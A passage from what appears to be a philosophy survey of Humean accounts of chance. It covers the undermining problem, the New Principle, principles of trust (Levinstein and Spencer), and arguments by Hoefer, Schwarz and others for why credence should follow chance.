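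Hoefer also warns that the revision might never end. The revision raises the chance of one head and one tail in the first two tosses from 1/2 to 5/9. In a long enough history, mixed pairs might still turn up at the old rate, and the revised chances would then differ from the frequencies and need revising again. But this regress doesn't arise in the ten-day world if we revise the chances by conditioning the original theory on its own truth, because all 252 histories lead to the same revised function, which gives them a total chance of 1.

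Hoefer's first point is enough to answer Belot, but it requires giving up the Basic Chance Principle. A Humean who keeps that principle has to give up independence, since independent tosses that each have a 1/2 chance of heads can't have a zero chance of all landing heads.

### Scientifically possible worlds

Bhogal and Hicks want to keep both, together with the best-system account. They propose that the world in which a fair coin lands heads ten million times is metaphysically impossible but scientifically possible, and that the Basic Chance Principle requires only scientific possibility.

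They arrive at this idea from a similar problem about laws. According to Newtonian physics, a particle alone in the universe would move in a straight line forever. Physicists discuss this case as a Newtonian one. But the best system for such a world would contain only the simple law that everything moves in a straight line, and nothing about gravity. So on the best-system account, no possible world has only one particle and Newton's laws.

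This also causes a problem for some ordinary reasoning. If our world is Newtonian, the statement "if there were only one particle, then if there were a second, gravity would attract them to each other" seems true. Yet on the best-system account, a world with one particle would have no law of gravity to make it true. Undermining has the same structure, because it also involves considering another world and asking what the laws or chances are there.

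Bhogal and Hicks therefore adopt an idea from Tim Maudlin, a critic of Humeanism. A model of a set of laws is a complete course of events that those laws allow. Maudlin holds that every model of a possible set of laws is a way that a world with those laws could be. Bhogal and Hicks agree that all these worlds are scientifically possible, but hold that many are metaphysically impossible. The laws of a fair coin allow ten million heads, so a world with exactly those laws and results is scientifically possible.

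Such a world contains no contradiction, because the best-system account is false there. Bhogal and Hicks treat the account as a theory of what explains the chances, rather than of what "chance" means, so one can call the coin fair in that world without misusing the word.

They also point out that scientists often use models that could not be literally true, such as those that treat water as continuous or allow fractions of a rabbit. *Counterpossible Reasoning in Physics* (2022) gives another reason to consider impossible cases. To evaluate a false theory, physicists have to work out what the world would be like if it were true. These examples show that impossible suppositions can be useful, but not that science needs worlds whose laws fail to fit their own events.

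### Conditioning on Humeanism

The new worlds help with the Basic Chance Principle but do not by themselves remove the contradiction about belief. A convinced Humean gives the impossible world zero credence, whereas the old principle requires a positive credence. Briggs (2009) raised this objection against Ward's projectivism in *The big bad bug bites anti-realists about chance*, and it applies here too.

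Bhogal and Hicks therefore also adopt the New Principle, but they change the effect of conditioning the chances. An undermining future conflicts with Humeanism and the chance theory together. On Lewis's approach, Humeanism is already built into the chance function, and we have to add the chance theory. Bhogal and Hicks instead build in the chance theory and leave out Humeanism, so conditioning on Humeanism changes the chances but conditioning on the chance theory does not.

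Let X be the proposition that heads has a chance of 1/2 on each toss, and F the proposition that all ten million tosses land heads. Humeanism implies a conditional statement, K: if X is true, F is false. The derivation then goes as follows:

1. Conditioning on the facts about chance changes nothing, so P(F given K) = P(F given K and X).
2. K and X together entail that F is false.
3. Therefore P(F given K and X) = 0.
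4. Therefore P(F given K) = 0.

A person who accepts Humeanism has K as part of their evidence, so by the New Principle they should give F zero credence.

The first line requires more than it seems to. Suppose that X has a chance q, that F has a chance y, and that conditioning on X leaves the chance of F at y. K is false only when X and F are both true, so

P(F given K) = y(1 − q) / (1 − qy)

If y is 1/16, as for four heads in the four-toss world, and q is 1/2, the result is 1/31. The result is zero only if q is 1, so X must itself have a chance of 1. It isn't enough that conditioning on X leaves the chances of coin tosses unchanged.

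Bhogal and Hicks say they don't mean this, because the chance function may not apply to X at all. But if it does, conditioning on X gives X a probability of 1. So if conditioning on X leaves the chances unchanged, X already had a chance of 1.

Their impossible worlds can justify this assumption. If the chance function ranges over every course of events that the actual laws allow, and those laws hold in all of these worlds, X is true in all of them. Without the impossible worlds, the assumption fails. For example, in the four-toss world, a simple frequentist who accepts only metaphysically possible worlds must identify X with the coin landing heads exactly twice, which has a chance of 6/16.

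The table compares the two approaches in the four-toss world before the first toss, assuming that all these propositions have chances. T is again the theory that heads has a chance of 1/2.

| | Lewis, Hall and Thau | Bhogal and Hicks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of four heads | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Chance of four heads with T true | 0 | 1/16 |
| Chance that T is true | 6/16 | 1 |
| Chance that simple frequentism is true | 1 | 6/16 |
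| Credence in four heads, given T and simple frequentism | 0 | 0 |
| Credence in heads on the first two tosses, given both | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The credences are the same because both approaches end up ruling out the ten sequences without exactly two heads. So Bhogal and Hicks don't change what a convinced Humean should expect from the coin. But their account avoids one of their objections to Lewis's version, because the chances no longer change when we condition them on the chance theory.

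On this view, however, Humeanism itself has a chance of being true. In the four-toss world, simple frequentism has a 37.5% chance of being true before the first toss. After heads, heads, tails, its chance is 50%, and the last toss settles whether it is true. Bhogal and Hicks accept that a metaphysically necessary truth need not have a chance of 1, since on their view chances only summarize frequencies. They compare Humeanism to questions such as whether matter is infinitely divisible, which there is no reason for a theory of chance to settle. But it seems odd that a coin toss could settle a question of that kind.

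### A version without chances for theories

Bhogal and Hicks can avoid this result, because they also offer a version in which neither the chance theory nor Humeanism is assigned a chance. People who accept both can infer that F is false and then condition the chances on not-F. This requires only that P(F given not-F) is zero, which is true for any chance function that gives not-F a positive chance.

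This version is more convincing, and makes the four-line derivation unnecessary. It also doesn't need a chance for the proposition that there are never any further tosses, because people can rely on their own evidence about how many tosses there are. If simple frequentists know that there are only four tosses and that the chance of heads is 1/2, they can infer that two will land heads, and condition the chances on that.

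They have to rule out every undermining future. Suppose someone in the four-toss world rules out only the sequence of four heads. Three of the fifteen remaining sequences begin with two heads, so this person's credence in heads on the first two tosses would be 1/5. If they rule out all ten undermining sequences, only one of the six that remain begins with two heads, so their credence is 1/6.

The proposal also requires a slight change to Bhogal and Hicks's New Principle, which requires people to condition the chances on all their evidence, "if defined". If the chance theory and Humeanism don't have chances, then chances conditional on evidence that includes them may well be undefined, and the principle wouldn't apply. The rule should instead be to condition on whatever the evidence implies about events that do have chances. This amendment seems reasonable and gives the right answers in the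 four-toss world.

### What impossible worlds cost

In this version, the repair for belief no longer depends on impossible worlds, which are needed only to satisfy the Basic Chance Principle. To use them for this, Bhogal and Hicks must deny that metaphysical possibility is the widest kind of possibility. They acknowledge this as a drawback, but think the denial fits recent work in metaphysics that gives more importance to explanation and essence than to possibility.

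How hard it is to accept impossible worlds depends partly on what worlds are. If a world is a set of propositions or some other abstract object, we can easily construct an impossible one by combining the proposition that the coin is fair with a description of ten million heads. Lewis, however, thought that other possible worlds were as real and concrete as ours. If the world with ten million heads were a concrete universe containing nothing but its mosaic, it would be hard to explain what made its coin fair. Adding something beyond the mosaic to make the coin fair would bring back the basic chances that Lewis could not understand.

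Bhogal and Hicks's reading also makes the Basic Chance Principle very easy to satisfy. Any law that gives an event a positive chance also allows that event, so by their definition there is always a scientifically possible world in which the event happens under the same law. Bigelow, Collins and Pargetter meant the principle as a test that a theory of chance could fail. On the new reading, the best-system account passes, but so would any other theory whose laws allow every event they give a positive chance. A Humean can still say that science requires only this connection between chance and possibility.

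Glynn had already adapted Schaffer's principle for a different purpose. He argues that a deterministic world can have real chances because chance is relative to a level of description. The laws of genetics can give a pea plant a 1/4 chance of having a certain combination of traits, even if the laws of physics and the exact positions of all the particles determine whether it has them. But this doesn't help with undermining, since ten million heads would change the law about coins at the level of coins.

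There may also be an easier way to satisfy the Basic Chance Principle. Bhogal and Hicks mention that any run of heads can be part of a longer sequence in which about half the tosses land heads. If F is only the proposition that these ten million tosses land heads, and not that they are the only tosses, then F is true in an ordinary possible world where 100 trillion more tosses follow, half of them heads. The total number of heads in that world is five million more than half, which is about one standard deviation for a fair coin and no reason to abandon a chance of 1/2. The chance of F before the first toss is then the same tiny number as in the actual world.

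This works only if the proposition that there are no more tosses has no chance, as Ismael argued about total histories. It also means Humeans must deny that a fair coin could land heads every time in a world with only ten million tosses. Anyone who can't accept that needs Bhogal and Hicks's impossible worlds, or a different account of chance.

### Chance in branching worlds

Saunders (2021), in *The Everett Interpretation*, claims that undermining disappears if the Everett (many-worlds) interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct. On this interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum process happens, each in a different branch of reality. Quantum mechanics gives each branch a weight, and Saunders identifies chances with ratios of these weights. The chances depend on the laws of quantum mechanics and history up to the present, so nothing that happens later in a branch can change them.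 If a quantum coin has equal weights for heads and tails, some branches contain only heads, even though the chance of heads was 1/2 there too. These branches share our history and our present chances, as the Basic Chance Principle requires. People in them will see misleading results and may reject the true theory, but Saunders argues that every account of chance has to allow for such bad luck. Saunders still reduces chance to something that isn't chancy, but that basis includes all the branches and the quantum relations between them. The account therefore doesn't defend Lewis's view, on which the events of a single world fix the chances in that world.

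## Is the New Principle strong enough for chance to guide belief?

Levinstein and Spencer argue that the New Principle, though consistent, permits absurd beliefs, because someone can obey it perfectly and still treat a high chance of an outcome as a reason to expect that it won't happen. They prove that some stronger rules that look acceptable to a Humean also conflict with Humean Supervenience. For simplicity, they consider only the chances at the start of the world and the credences of a person who has no evidence yet.

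### Chances that point the wrong way

Their example has only two possible worlds, w and v. Whichever world is actual has a chance of 0.1, and the other has a chance of 0.9. You give each world a credence of 0.5.

You satisfy the New Principle. The chance theory for w is true only if w is actual, so your credence in w given that theory is 1. The chance of w given that theory is 0.1 / 0.1, which is also 1. But w has a high chance only if v is actual, so if you learn that w has a 90% chance, you can be certain that w is not actual.

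You are treating chance as an anti-expert. Someone treats chance as an anti-expert about A if, for some number x, their credence in A is

- less than x, given that the chance of A is at least x, and
- at least x, given that the chance of A is less than x.

In the example, with x at 0.9, your credence in w is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

Suppose that you win £1 for naming the actual world and lose £1 for naming the other one. If you always name the world with the higher chance, you are certain to lose, so you would do better to guess. Levinstein and Spencer conclude that the New Principle is too weak, since it allows chance to be "an anti-guide to life".

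A best-system account would probably never produce these chances. The chance function that holds in v would fit w nine times as well as w's own, and the two functions are mirror images, so neither is simpler. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, accept that the right Humean account may exclude cases like this. But they use a similar example to argue that if chances did behave in this way, nobody should defer to them, and that the New Principle does not explain why.

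### Three principles of trust

The old principle does exclude anti-expertise, but it also leads to the contradiction. Levinstein and Spencer therefore look for something in between. They replace the requirement that credence should equal a known chance with a requirement about minimums:

C(A given that the chance of A is at least x) ≥ x

According to Simple Trust, if all you learn is that an outcome A has at least a 70% chance, your credence in A should be at least 70%. Applied to not-A, the same rule implies that if all you learn is that the chance of A is at most x, your credence in A should be at most x.

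Suppose we swap the chances in the example, so that whichever world is actual has a chance of 0.9. Given that the chance of w is 0.9, your credence in w is still 1, because w has that chance only if it is actual. That credence violates the old principle, which requires 0.9, but Simple Trust allows it because 1 is more than 0.9. The chances are modest, since each chance function gives 0.1 to the world where the other is correct, but they still favor the actual world.

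Resilient Trust extends the rule to conditional chances:

C(A given B and that the chance of A given B is at least x) ≥ x

Total Trust applies to quantities, such as next year's rainfall or the payoff of a bet, as well as to propositions. The expected value of a quantity is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities, which can be either your credences or the chances. Total Trust requires your expected value for a quantity to be at least x, conditional on its expected value according to the chances being at least x.

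Levinstein and Spencer illustrate this with a timid forecaster. Suppose the forecaster may predict that a company will lose £1 million, break even or make £1 million. You consider the three predictions equally likely and think the true result will be double the prediction. You don't match the forecasts, but you trust them in this sense. For example, given a forecast of at least £1 million, you expect £2 million, and given a forecast of at least zero, you expect £1 million.

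The old principle entails Total Trust, which entails Resilient Trust, which entails Simple Trust, and none of these entailments can be reversed. Dorst and colleagues prove that Resilient Trust also entails the New Principle, so Total Trust and Resilient Trust both lie strictly between the old principle and the new one. Simple Trust is usually placed there too, but by itself it doesn't quite entail the New Principle. The New Principle fixes how you divide your credence among worlds that share a chance function, while Simple Trust may leave you some freedom.

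### Accuracy and choice

One reason to accept these principles is that we expect the chances to be more accurate than our uninformed guesses. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 for a truth and to 0 for a falsehood, and a common measure of inaccuracy is the square of that distance. In the original two-world example, your credence of 0.5 in w has an inaccuracy of 0.25 whichever world is actual. The chance of w has an inaccuracy of 0.81 in both worlds.

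*Accuracy, Deference, and Chance* (Levinstein 2023) uses accuracy to argue for a trust principle that permits modest chances. Mathematically, a person satisfies Simple Trust if and only if they expect the chances to be at least as accurate as their own credences on every acceptable measure of accuracy. An acceptable measure must, among other things, be strictly proper, which means that anyone with coherent credences expects those credences to be more accurate than any other particular set. Dorst and colleagues extend this result to estimates of quantities, where the corresponding principle is Total Trust.

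The other reason concerns decisions. Suppose you could hand a choice over to chance, so that you automatically got whichever option had the highest expected value according to the actual chances, even if you didn't know what they were. If chance is a good guide, this should never seem worse to you than choosing for yourself. Dorst and colleagues prove that a person will always be willing to hand over their choices if and only if they satisfy Total Trust.

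Simple and Resilient Trust are not enough for this, as an example with three worlds shows. A gamble pays 29 in one world and loses 3 or 13 in the others:

| World | Payoff | Your credence in the world | Expected payoff, by the chances in that world |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 29 | 0.17 | 6.9 |
| v | −3 | 0.56 | 0.3 |
| u | −13 | 0.27 | 0.6 |

Whichever world is actual, the chances give the gamble a positive expected payoff, so you would always take it if you chose according to them. But your own credences give it an expected payoff of −0.26, so you would rather refuse it. You satisfy Resilient Trust for these chances but not Total Trust.

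Even Total Trust permits credences that many people would find strange. Suppose you give two worlds a credence of 0.5 each, and the first has a chance of 0.9 if it is actual and 0.2 if it is not. The average of its possible chances, weighted by your credences, is 0.55, but Total Trust lets your credence in it stay at 0.5. So Total Trust does not restore the averaging rule that Roberts and Ismael relied on. Levinstein and Spencer argue that no rule weaker than Total Trust is adequate, but they leave open whether an adequate rule would have to be stronger.

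### Six tosses

Simple frequentism violates even Simple Trust. Suppose that a world's whole history is six coin tosses, and consider the proposition that exactly two or exactly four of them land heads:

| Heads in all of history | Chance of heads on each toss | Chance of two or four heads | Are there two or four heads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 1/6 | 0.21 | No |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.41 | Yes |
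| 3 | 1/2 | 0.47 | No |
| 4 | 2/3 | 0.41 | Yes |
| 5 | 5/6 | 0.21 | No |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | No |

The proposition that there are two or four heads has its highest chance when there are three heads, which makes it false. With three heads, the chance of heads is 1/2, so two heads and four heads each have a chance of about 0.23, for a total of about 0.47. With two heads, the chance of heads is 1/3, so two heads have a chance of about 0.33 and four heads about 0.08, for a total of about 0.41.

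If you learn that the chance of two or four heads is at least 0.45, you can infer that there are exactly three heads. Your credence in two or four heads should then be 0, but Simple Trust requires it to be at least 0.45. Changing your starting credences won't help unless you rule out three heads altogether, because the proposition that there are two or four heads is false in every world where its chance is that high.

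One can turn this into a bad bet. Suppose a ticket costs 45p and pays £1 if there are two or four heads. If you give each possible number of heads a credence of 1/7, the ticket is worth about 29p to you, so you wouldn't buy it. If you let the chances determine whether you buy, you would buy the ticket only if there were three heads, in which case it would pay nothing. You would lose 6.4p on average, compared with refusing the ticket.

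Levinstein and Spencer trace the failure to a principle about possibility that follows from Simple Trust. If A could have a chance of at least x, with x above zero, there must be a possible world in which A is true and has a chance of at least x. This is weaker than the Basic Chance Principle, which requires the chance in that world to be exactly the same. Ordinary undermining futures often pass the weaker test. For example, six heads pass because they have a chance of 1/64 if the chance of heads is 1/2, and they occur in a world where their chance is 1, but "two or four heads" fails the test.

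The argument doesn't require full frequentism, because one suitable sequence for each number of heads would be enough. For example, the chance of heads might be 1/3 in one sequence with two heads and 2/3 in one sequence with four heads. The chance that one of these two sequences occurs is then about 0.027 if one of them does occur, and 0.031 if the chance of heads is 1/2.

Levinstein and Spencer state the result for worlds with more than four tosses, but it also holds in the four-toss world. The chance of "one or three heads" is 0.5 if there are exactly two heads, and 0.47 if there are one or three. The New Principle gives the proposition a credence of 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

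A theorem in *Deference Done Better* provides another way to check this. Conditioning a chance function on its own truth gives its "informed" version. Dorst and colleagues prove that someone can totally trust the chances only if every chance function they consider possible is a weighted average of its own informed version and the other chance functions it leaves open. If the chance of heads is 1/2, the proposition that the four tosses land either HTTT or THHH has a chance of 1/8. The informed version of that function gives the proposition a chance of zero, as do the functions for all heads and all tails. The functions for 1/4 and 3/4 each give it 30/256. To reach 1/8, these two would need a combined weight of 16/15, but the weights in an average can't add up to more than 1.

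### A theorem about large worlds

Simple frequentism is an easy target, since few Humeans accept it. Levinstein and Spencer therefore prove a more general result, which they call Serious Triviality. It concerns a series of larger and larger worlds, each consisting only of coin tosses, in which the sequence of results fixes the chances. Let us say that a world has constant chances if its tosses are independent and all have the same chance of heads. The theorem does not require every world to have constant chances. For example, if ten heads come first and then ten tails, the best system may have a law that says exactly that. It makes five assumptions:

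- Symmetry. If a sequence has constant chances, then swapping all its heads and tails swaps the chances of heads and tails.
- Fifty/Fifty. The number of tosses is even, and at least one sequence with equal numbers of heads and tails gives heads a constant chance of 1/2.
- Sufficiency. For every number of heads between a quarter and a half of the tosses, at least one sequence has constant chances. So does at least one sequence with a single head fewer than the smallest number for which the chance can be 1/2, if there is such a sequence.
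- Boundedness. Constant chances don't become vanishingly rare as worlds get larger. More exactly, there is some fixed share, which may be as small as you like, such that in any large enough world, if one sequence with a certain number of heads has constant chances, then at least that share of the sequences with the same number of heads do too.
- Monotonicity. Take two constant chance functions, one with a lower chance of heads. It must also give a lower probability to the proposition that n heads in n tosses have a chance of at least (1/2)^n. This technical condition excludes odd cases in which sequences with few heads somehow give a high chance to all heads.

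Boundedness is the most important of these. Levinstein and Spencer defend it by comparing a long sequence of coin flips to a television screen filled with black and white dots. Most arrangements of the dots are noise, and the share that form a picture shrinks as the screen gets larger. Likewise, most long sequences have no pattern, beyond their frequency of heads, that a simple law could capture.

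It follows that, once the worlds are large enough, a person who gives every sequence some credence can totally trust the chances only if every constant chance of heads is 1/2, except perhaps in worlds where all the tosses land the same way. A coin that lands heads 300,000 times in a million tosses, in no obvious order, would then be unable to have a constant 30% chance of heads. Science needs chances other than 1/2, so if the assumptions are correct, a Humean has to give up Total Trust.

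The proof is easier if we assume that every sequence has constant chances. It uses the fact that if anyone can totally trust the chances, each possible chance function must satisfy the principles of trust when we substitute it for C. Suppose there are n tosses. Let h be the chance of heads in a world with exactly one head. By symmetry, the chance of heads in a world with exactly one tail is 1 − h.

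1. For a coin with any constant chance p of heads, the chance that there are no tails, given that there is at most one, is p / (n(1 − p) + p). This gets larger as p does.
2. Let x be this conditional chance in a world with exactly one tail. In a world with no tails, it is at least x, because trust does not allow the chance of heads to fall as the number of heads rises. It is therefore at least x in every world with at most one tail.
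3. So learning that this conditional chance is at least x adds nothing to learning that there is at most one tail. By Resilient Trust, the chance function of the one-head world must also give "no tails" a chance of at least x, given at most one tail.
4. By line 1, this requires h to be at least 1 − h, and so at least 1/2.
5. But the chance of heads in a world with one head can't be higher than in a world with n − 1 heads, so h is at most 1 − h. Therefore h is 1/2, and so is the chance of heads in every world between these two.

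In the four-toss world under simple frequentism, h is 1/4 and 1 − h is 3/4. The conditional chance in line 1 is then 1/13 in a world with one head and 3/7 in a world with one tail, so the requirement in line 3 fails.

Large worlds cause trouble even if some sequences don't have constant chances. Suppose there are 1,000 tosses and that constant chances of 0.45 and 0.5 for heads are both possible. In any world where heads has a constant chance of 1/2 or more, the chance that all 1,000 tosses land heads is at least (1/2)^1000. By Simple Trust, the function for 0.45 must also give all heads a probability of at least (1/2)^1000, on the supposition that the chance of all heads is that high. But without this supposition, the probability is only 0.45^1000, which is smaller by a factor of more than 10^45. Conditioning can raise it that much only if the function gives the supposition a probability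 of less than 1 in 10^45.

But the same function gives about a 0.08% chance that at least half the tosses land heads. The supposition can be so improbable only if fewer than 1 in 10^42 of those sequences, weighted by their chances, have a constant chance of 1/2 or more. Boundedness requires this share to stay above some fixed minimum, but the share that Simple Trust allows shrinks towards zero as the number of tosses grows.

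### Could a Humean deny that the chances are so close together?

No published reply to these theorems seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, but Humeans have several possible answers. One is to deny that so many different chances are possible. The six-toss argument requires chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3 in worlds of the same size, and a best system might use only a few simple values. Levinstein and Spencer reply that this is an odd position for a Humean, who already holds that chances can't be too far from frequencies and would now have to add that they sometimes can't be too close either. For example, a coin could land heads in a third of its tosses but could not have a 1/3 chance of heads on each toss.

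Rounding to simpler values creates another problem. Simple Trust requires that the actual chance function give the actual world at least as high a chance as any other possible chance function does, but the best-system account lets simplicity outweigh fit. Suppose again that in a world of 1,000 tosses, the chance of heads is 1/2 if there are from 450 to 550 heads, and jumps to 0.55 just above that range. If exactly 550 tosses land heads, the chance of that outcome is only about 0.0002, because the chance of heads is 1/2. The outcome would have a chance of about 0.025 if the chance of heads were 0.55, but then the number of heads could not be 550. So anyone who learns that getting exactly 550 heads has a chance of at least 0.02 can be certain that it won't happen.

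One could avoid this by moving the jump to 526 heads, the point where 0.55 begins to fit better than 1/2. But consider a sequence with 526 heads and its mirror image, which has 474. A chance of 1/2 fits both equally well, while 0.55 fits the first slightly better than 1/2 does but fits the second very badly. The chance that one or the other occurs is therefore about 65% higher if the chance of heads is 1/2 than if it is 0.55. Yet if the chance of heads is 1/2, neither sequence occurs. If the theory treats heads and tails symmetrically, the chance of heads would have to jump from 1/2 to about 2/3 to avoid both problems. Few Humeans would accept a theory on which no coin in a world of 1,000 tosses could have a 60% chance of landing heads.

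### Do such simple worlds matter?

The failure also occurs in larger worlds, so Lewis could not avoid it by saying, as he might about the four-toss world, that a world of six tosses is too small to have genuine chances. Suppose that history consists of a million tosses and simple frequentism is true. Consider the proposition that the number of heads differs from 500,000 by at least 250 and at most 500. If exactly half the tosses land heads, the proposition is false but has a chance of about 30%. If it is true, its chance is between about 24% and 28%.

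A Humean can more plausibly object that these worlds are too simple, whatever their size. They contain only coin tosses, and the number of tosses is known. Levinstein and Spencer accept that their results concern finite worlds with a fixed number of tosses, and that our best theories are unlikely to treat the universe as one long run of independent tosses. But some of the results extend to cases where the number of tosses varies between worlds. If Simple Trust fails for every possible world with exactly six tosses, then Resilient Trust fails more generally, because we can condition on there being six.

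Infinite worlds and worlds without a precise chance function remain largely unexplored. Belot proved that in some infinite worlds credences can satisfy the old principle, and therefore every principle of trust, so the conflict disappears there. But a Humean who relied on this would be assuming that chance processes go on forever. Levinstein and Spencer suspect that more realistic finite worlds would make the conflict worse, though they have not proved it. They ask Humeans to prove that Humean Supervenience is compatible with some strong enough rule, under reasonable assumptions about science.

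Bhogal and Hicks's impossible worlds suggest an answer. Suppose a person begins with some credence in worlds where a fair coin lands heads every time, and takes Humeanism into account only later. They could initially satisfy the old principle, and so all the principles of trust. Adding Humeanism would change their credences in the way the New Principle requires. Humeanism would then be similar to inadmissible evidence, such as news from a time traveller. But a reasonable person would have to start with some credence in worlds that, according to the Humean, are metaphysically impossible.

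### Is trust required?

A Humean may also reject the demand for trust. The New Principle amounts to the old principle applied to informed chances, so anyone who follows it already has a perfect guide in P(A given T). Levinstein and Spencer agree, but object that the New Principle links belief to the informed chances, and only indirectly to the ordinary chances. If the two can differ without limit, as in the two-world example, the principle doesn't explain why anyone should care about the ordinary chances, which are the ones that appear in physics.

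The argument from accuracy is also open to question, because it requires you to expect the chances to be at least as accurate as your own credences on every acceptable measure. In the six-toss world, if you give each possible number of heads a credence of 1/7, your credence in two or four heads is 2/7. Its expected squared error is about 0.20, compared with about 0.14 for the chance. So on this popular measure, you should expect the chance to be more accurate, even though Simple Trust fails. You would expect your own credence to do better only on a measure that heavily weighted whether a probability was above or below a threshold like 0.45. Dorst and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophers regard squared error as the only reasonable measure, and that requiring chance to do better on that measure alone would not yield any of the principles of trust.

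The argument from choice is harder to dismiss, because the ticket for two or four heads shows a real loss. But the loss is limited when the bet concerns only a small part of history. Suppose simple frequentism is true, there are N tosses in total, and A concerns only k of them. As in sampling from an urn, credence in A, given any one chance theory, differs from the chance of A by at most (k − 1)/N, as long as k − 1 is no more than half of N. If you know only that the chance of A is at least x, your credence is an average over theories that all give A at least that chance. The New Principle therefore guarantees that

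C(A given that the chance of A is at least x) ≥ x − (k − 1)/N

In a world of a million tosses, your credence in a claim about a thousand of them can fall at most 0.1 percentage points short of what Simple Trust requires. If all the possible payoffs of a decision lie within £100 of each other and depend only on those thousand tosses, basing your choice on the chances can cost you at most 20p on average.

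Lewis defended the old principle in much the same way. This defence would not satisfy Levinstein and Spencer, who want a rule that holds for every proposition, including propositions about the whole of history. A Humean can reply that nobody makes bets that depend on every coin toss or every atomic decay in the history of the universe, and that a guide can be useful without being reliable about such propositions.

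## Does the best-system account explain why belief should follow chance?

Lewis kept the best-system account partly out of loyalty to Hume and partly because he thought that it could explain why belief should follow chance, and that primitive chances could not. If he was right, a Humean can reasonably accept a slightly revised Principal Principle, because the account would explain why it holds. Otherwise, there is much less reason to repair the account.

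### The argument from frequencies

Suppose you know that exactly 80 of 100 seeds will germinate, but you know nothing that distinguishes one seed from another. Your credences that the individual seeds will germinate must add up to 80, the number you expect to germinate. If no seed seems more likely to germinate than any other, your credence for each must be 0.8.

On simple frequentism, saying that each seed has a 0.8 chance of germinating is the same as saying that 80% of them germinate, so by this argument your credence should match the chance. On the best-system account, the frequency of a common kind of event is close to its chance, so your credence should also be close to the chance.

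Schwarz, in *From Chance to Credence*, points out that this falls short of the Principal Principle. Some chance events are too rare for their frequency to be a guide. Past results are also a problem, because someone who knows the overall frequency should expect fewer heads after an early excess of them. But the New Principle requires the same correction under simple frequentism, so past results are a problem only for a derivation of the original Principal Principle.

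Schwarz derives the New Principle for a world of ten tosses. Suppose that heads has a chance of 1/2 if there are five heads in no obvious order. There are 252 sequences with five heads, and 248 remain after excluding the two that strictly alternate and the two in which all five heads come first or last. The chance function gives each remaining sequence the same chance, and a person with no reason to favour any of them gives them equal credence. Conditional on the chance theory, each sequence therefore has a chance of 1/248 and a credence of 1/248. Since 55 of these sequences begin with two heads, credence in that result should be 55/248, or about 0.222, rather than the 0.25 that the old principle requires.

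Schwarz also suggested an explanation based on evidence. By Bayes' theorem and the Principal Principle, seeing an event should raise your credence in theories that gave it a high chance. This makes sense if chances come from the best system, because a good system gives high probabilities to events that happen. But this explanation shows only why your credence should rise, not why it should rise by exactly the factor in Bayes' theorem.

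### Hoefer's argument from success

Hoefer (2007), in *The Third Way on Objective Probability*, argues that following the chances is a successful policy. His version of the best-system account covers roulette wheels, diseases and trains as well as fundamental physics. Suppose that history contains a very large number of coin tosses and that the best system gives heads the same chance, x, on each. The argument then runs as follows:

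1. The frequency of heads over all of history is close to x, or x would not be the chance.
2. The heads are spread fairly evenly and in no obvious order, or the best system would contain a more complicated law.
3. So in most runs of n tosses, where n is fairly large but still a small part of history, the proportion of heads is close to x.
4. If you have to guess the proportion in each run, you will usually do better by always guessing x than by always guessing some noticeably different number.
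5. Having a credence of x throughout a run just means having that credence on each toss, so it is also reasonable for a single toss.

For example, suppose that half of all tosses land heads, in no obvious order. If you guess 50% heads for every run of 100 tosses and a rival guesses 60%, you will be closer in about 82% of the runs and tie in another 5%. In runs of 1,000, you will be closer about 99.9% of the time.

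"Most" and "usually" refer here to the number of runs in actual history. Someone who believes in propensities can say only that guessing x has a high chance of doing better, and then has to explain why a high chance of success should matter to us.

Hoefer's argument supports the old principle as an approximation. It gives no reason to prefer a credence of 0.5 to one of 0.5001, and it applies only to small parts of history. Briggs's objection to restricting the old principle in this way applies only to an exact rule, so it doesn't affect Hoefer's argument.

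The argument is weaker for rare events. Hoefer imagines a 43-slot roulette wheel that people spin only 800 times. The best system gives each slot a chance of 1/43 because of the wheel's symmetry and the behaviour of other wheels, but double zero comes up 32 times, or once in 25 spins. If 12 of those results fall in the last 90 spins, a guess of 1/43 will do better than 1/25 for most of the wheel's history. Over all 800 spins, 1/25 does better, though not by much. If an outcome has a frequency f and you give it a constant credence g, your average squared error is

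f(1 − f) + (g − f)²

So the frequency is always the best constant credence over the whole record. Using 1/43 instead of 1/25 raises the error only from 0.0384 to about 0.0387.

The same reasoning implies, surprisingly, that belief should not always follow the chances physicists might calculate from the behaviour of particles. In Hoefer's example, the 9:37 train is late on 15% of mornings, but the laws for particles give it about a 30% chance of being late each day. Those laws may summarize particle events extremely well and still be wrong about trains, which are a tiny and unusual part of the mosaic. Hoefer concludes that you should be 15% confident that the train will be late.

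Step 5 also needs more support. A policy's success in most runs is a reason to adopt it now only if you have no reason to think the present run is unusual. As with the seeds, you have to be indifferent about which case is yours. Khawaja reports Fernandes's argument that other Humean justifications of the principle also depend on indifference.

In *Making Fit Fit*, Hicks (2016) connects chance with accuracy more directly. As Khawaja explains it, Hicks defines the chance function as the most accurate function that treats cases alike whenever no evidence could distinguish them. If you know the chances but your credences differ from them, you must either treat indistinguishable cases differently or be less accurate. Khawaja accepts this derivation but notes that it applies most naturally to people who already know the chances.

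### Exchangeable credences

Schwarz (2014), in *Proving the Principal Principle*, turns the argument about the seeds into a more general proof. The proof relies on your credences being exchangeable, which means that they don't depend on the order of the results. For example, you give HHT, HTH and THH the same credence.

If a chance theory implies that the frequency of heads is close to x, your credence in heads on any one toss must be close to x. If the history is long, your credence that two particular tosses both land heads must be close to x², because the tosses are like tickets drawn from a very large urn. So the old principle holds approximately for events that make up a small part of history.

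But credences given a best-system theory can't be perfectly exchangeable, because the theory excludes sequences with an obvious pattern and allows others with the same number of heads. Among the 248 sequences in the ten-toss example, 55 have heads on the first and second tosses but only 54 have heads on the first and third. The difference is small, but an exact proof needs more than exchangeability.

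### Laws that require randomness

In October 2025 Jeffrey Barrett and Eddy Chen offered an exact derivation for infinite histories in *Algorithmic Randomness, Exchangeability, and the Principal Principle*. Their law requires the whole infinite sequence of tosses to be Martin-Löf random for a fair coin, rather than merely giving each toss a 1/2 chance of landing heads. Roughly, the sequence must pass every test for patterns that a computer program could carry out. In any such sequence the frequency of heads approaches 1/2. The law excludes a sequence that alternates between heads and tails forever, but it allows any finite beginning, even a million heads in a row.

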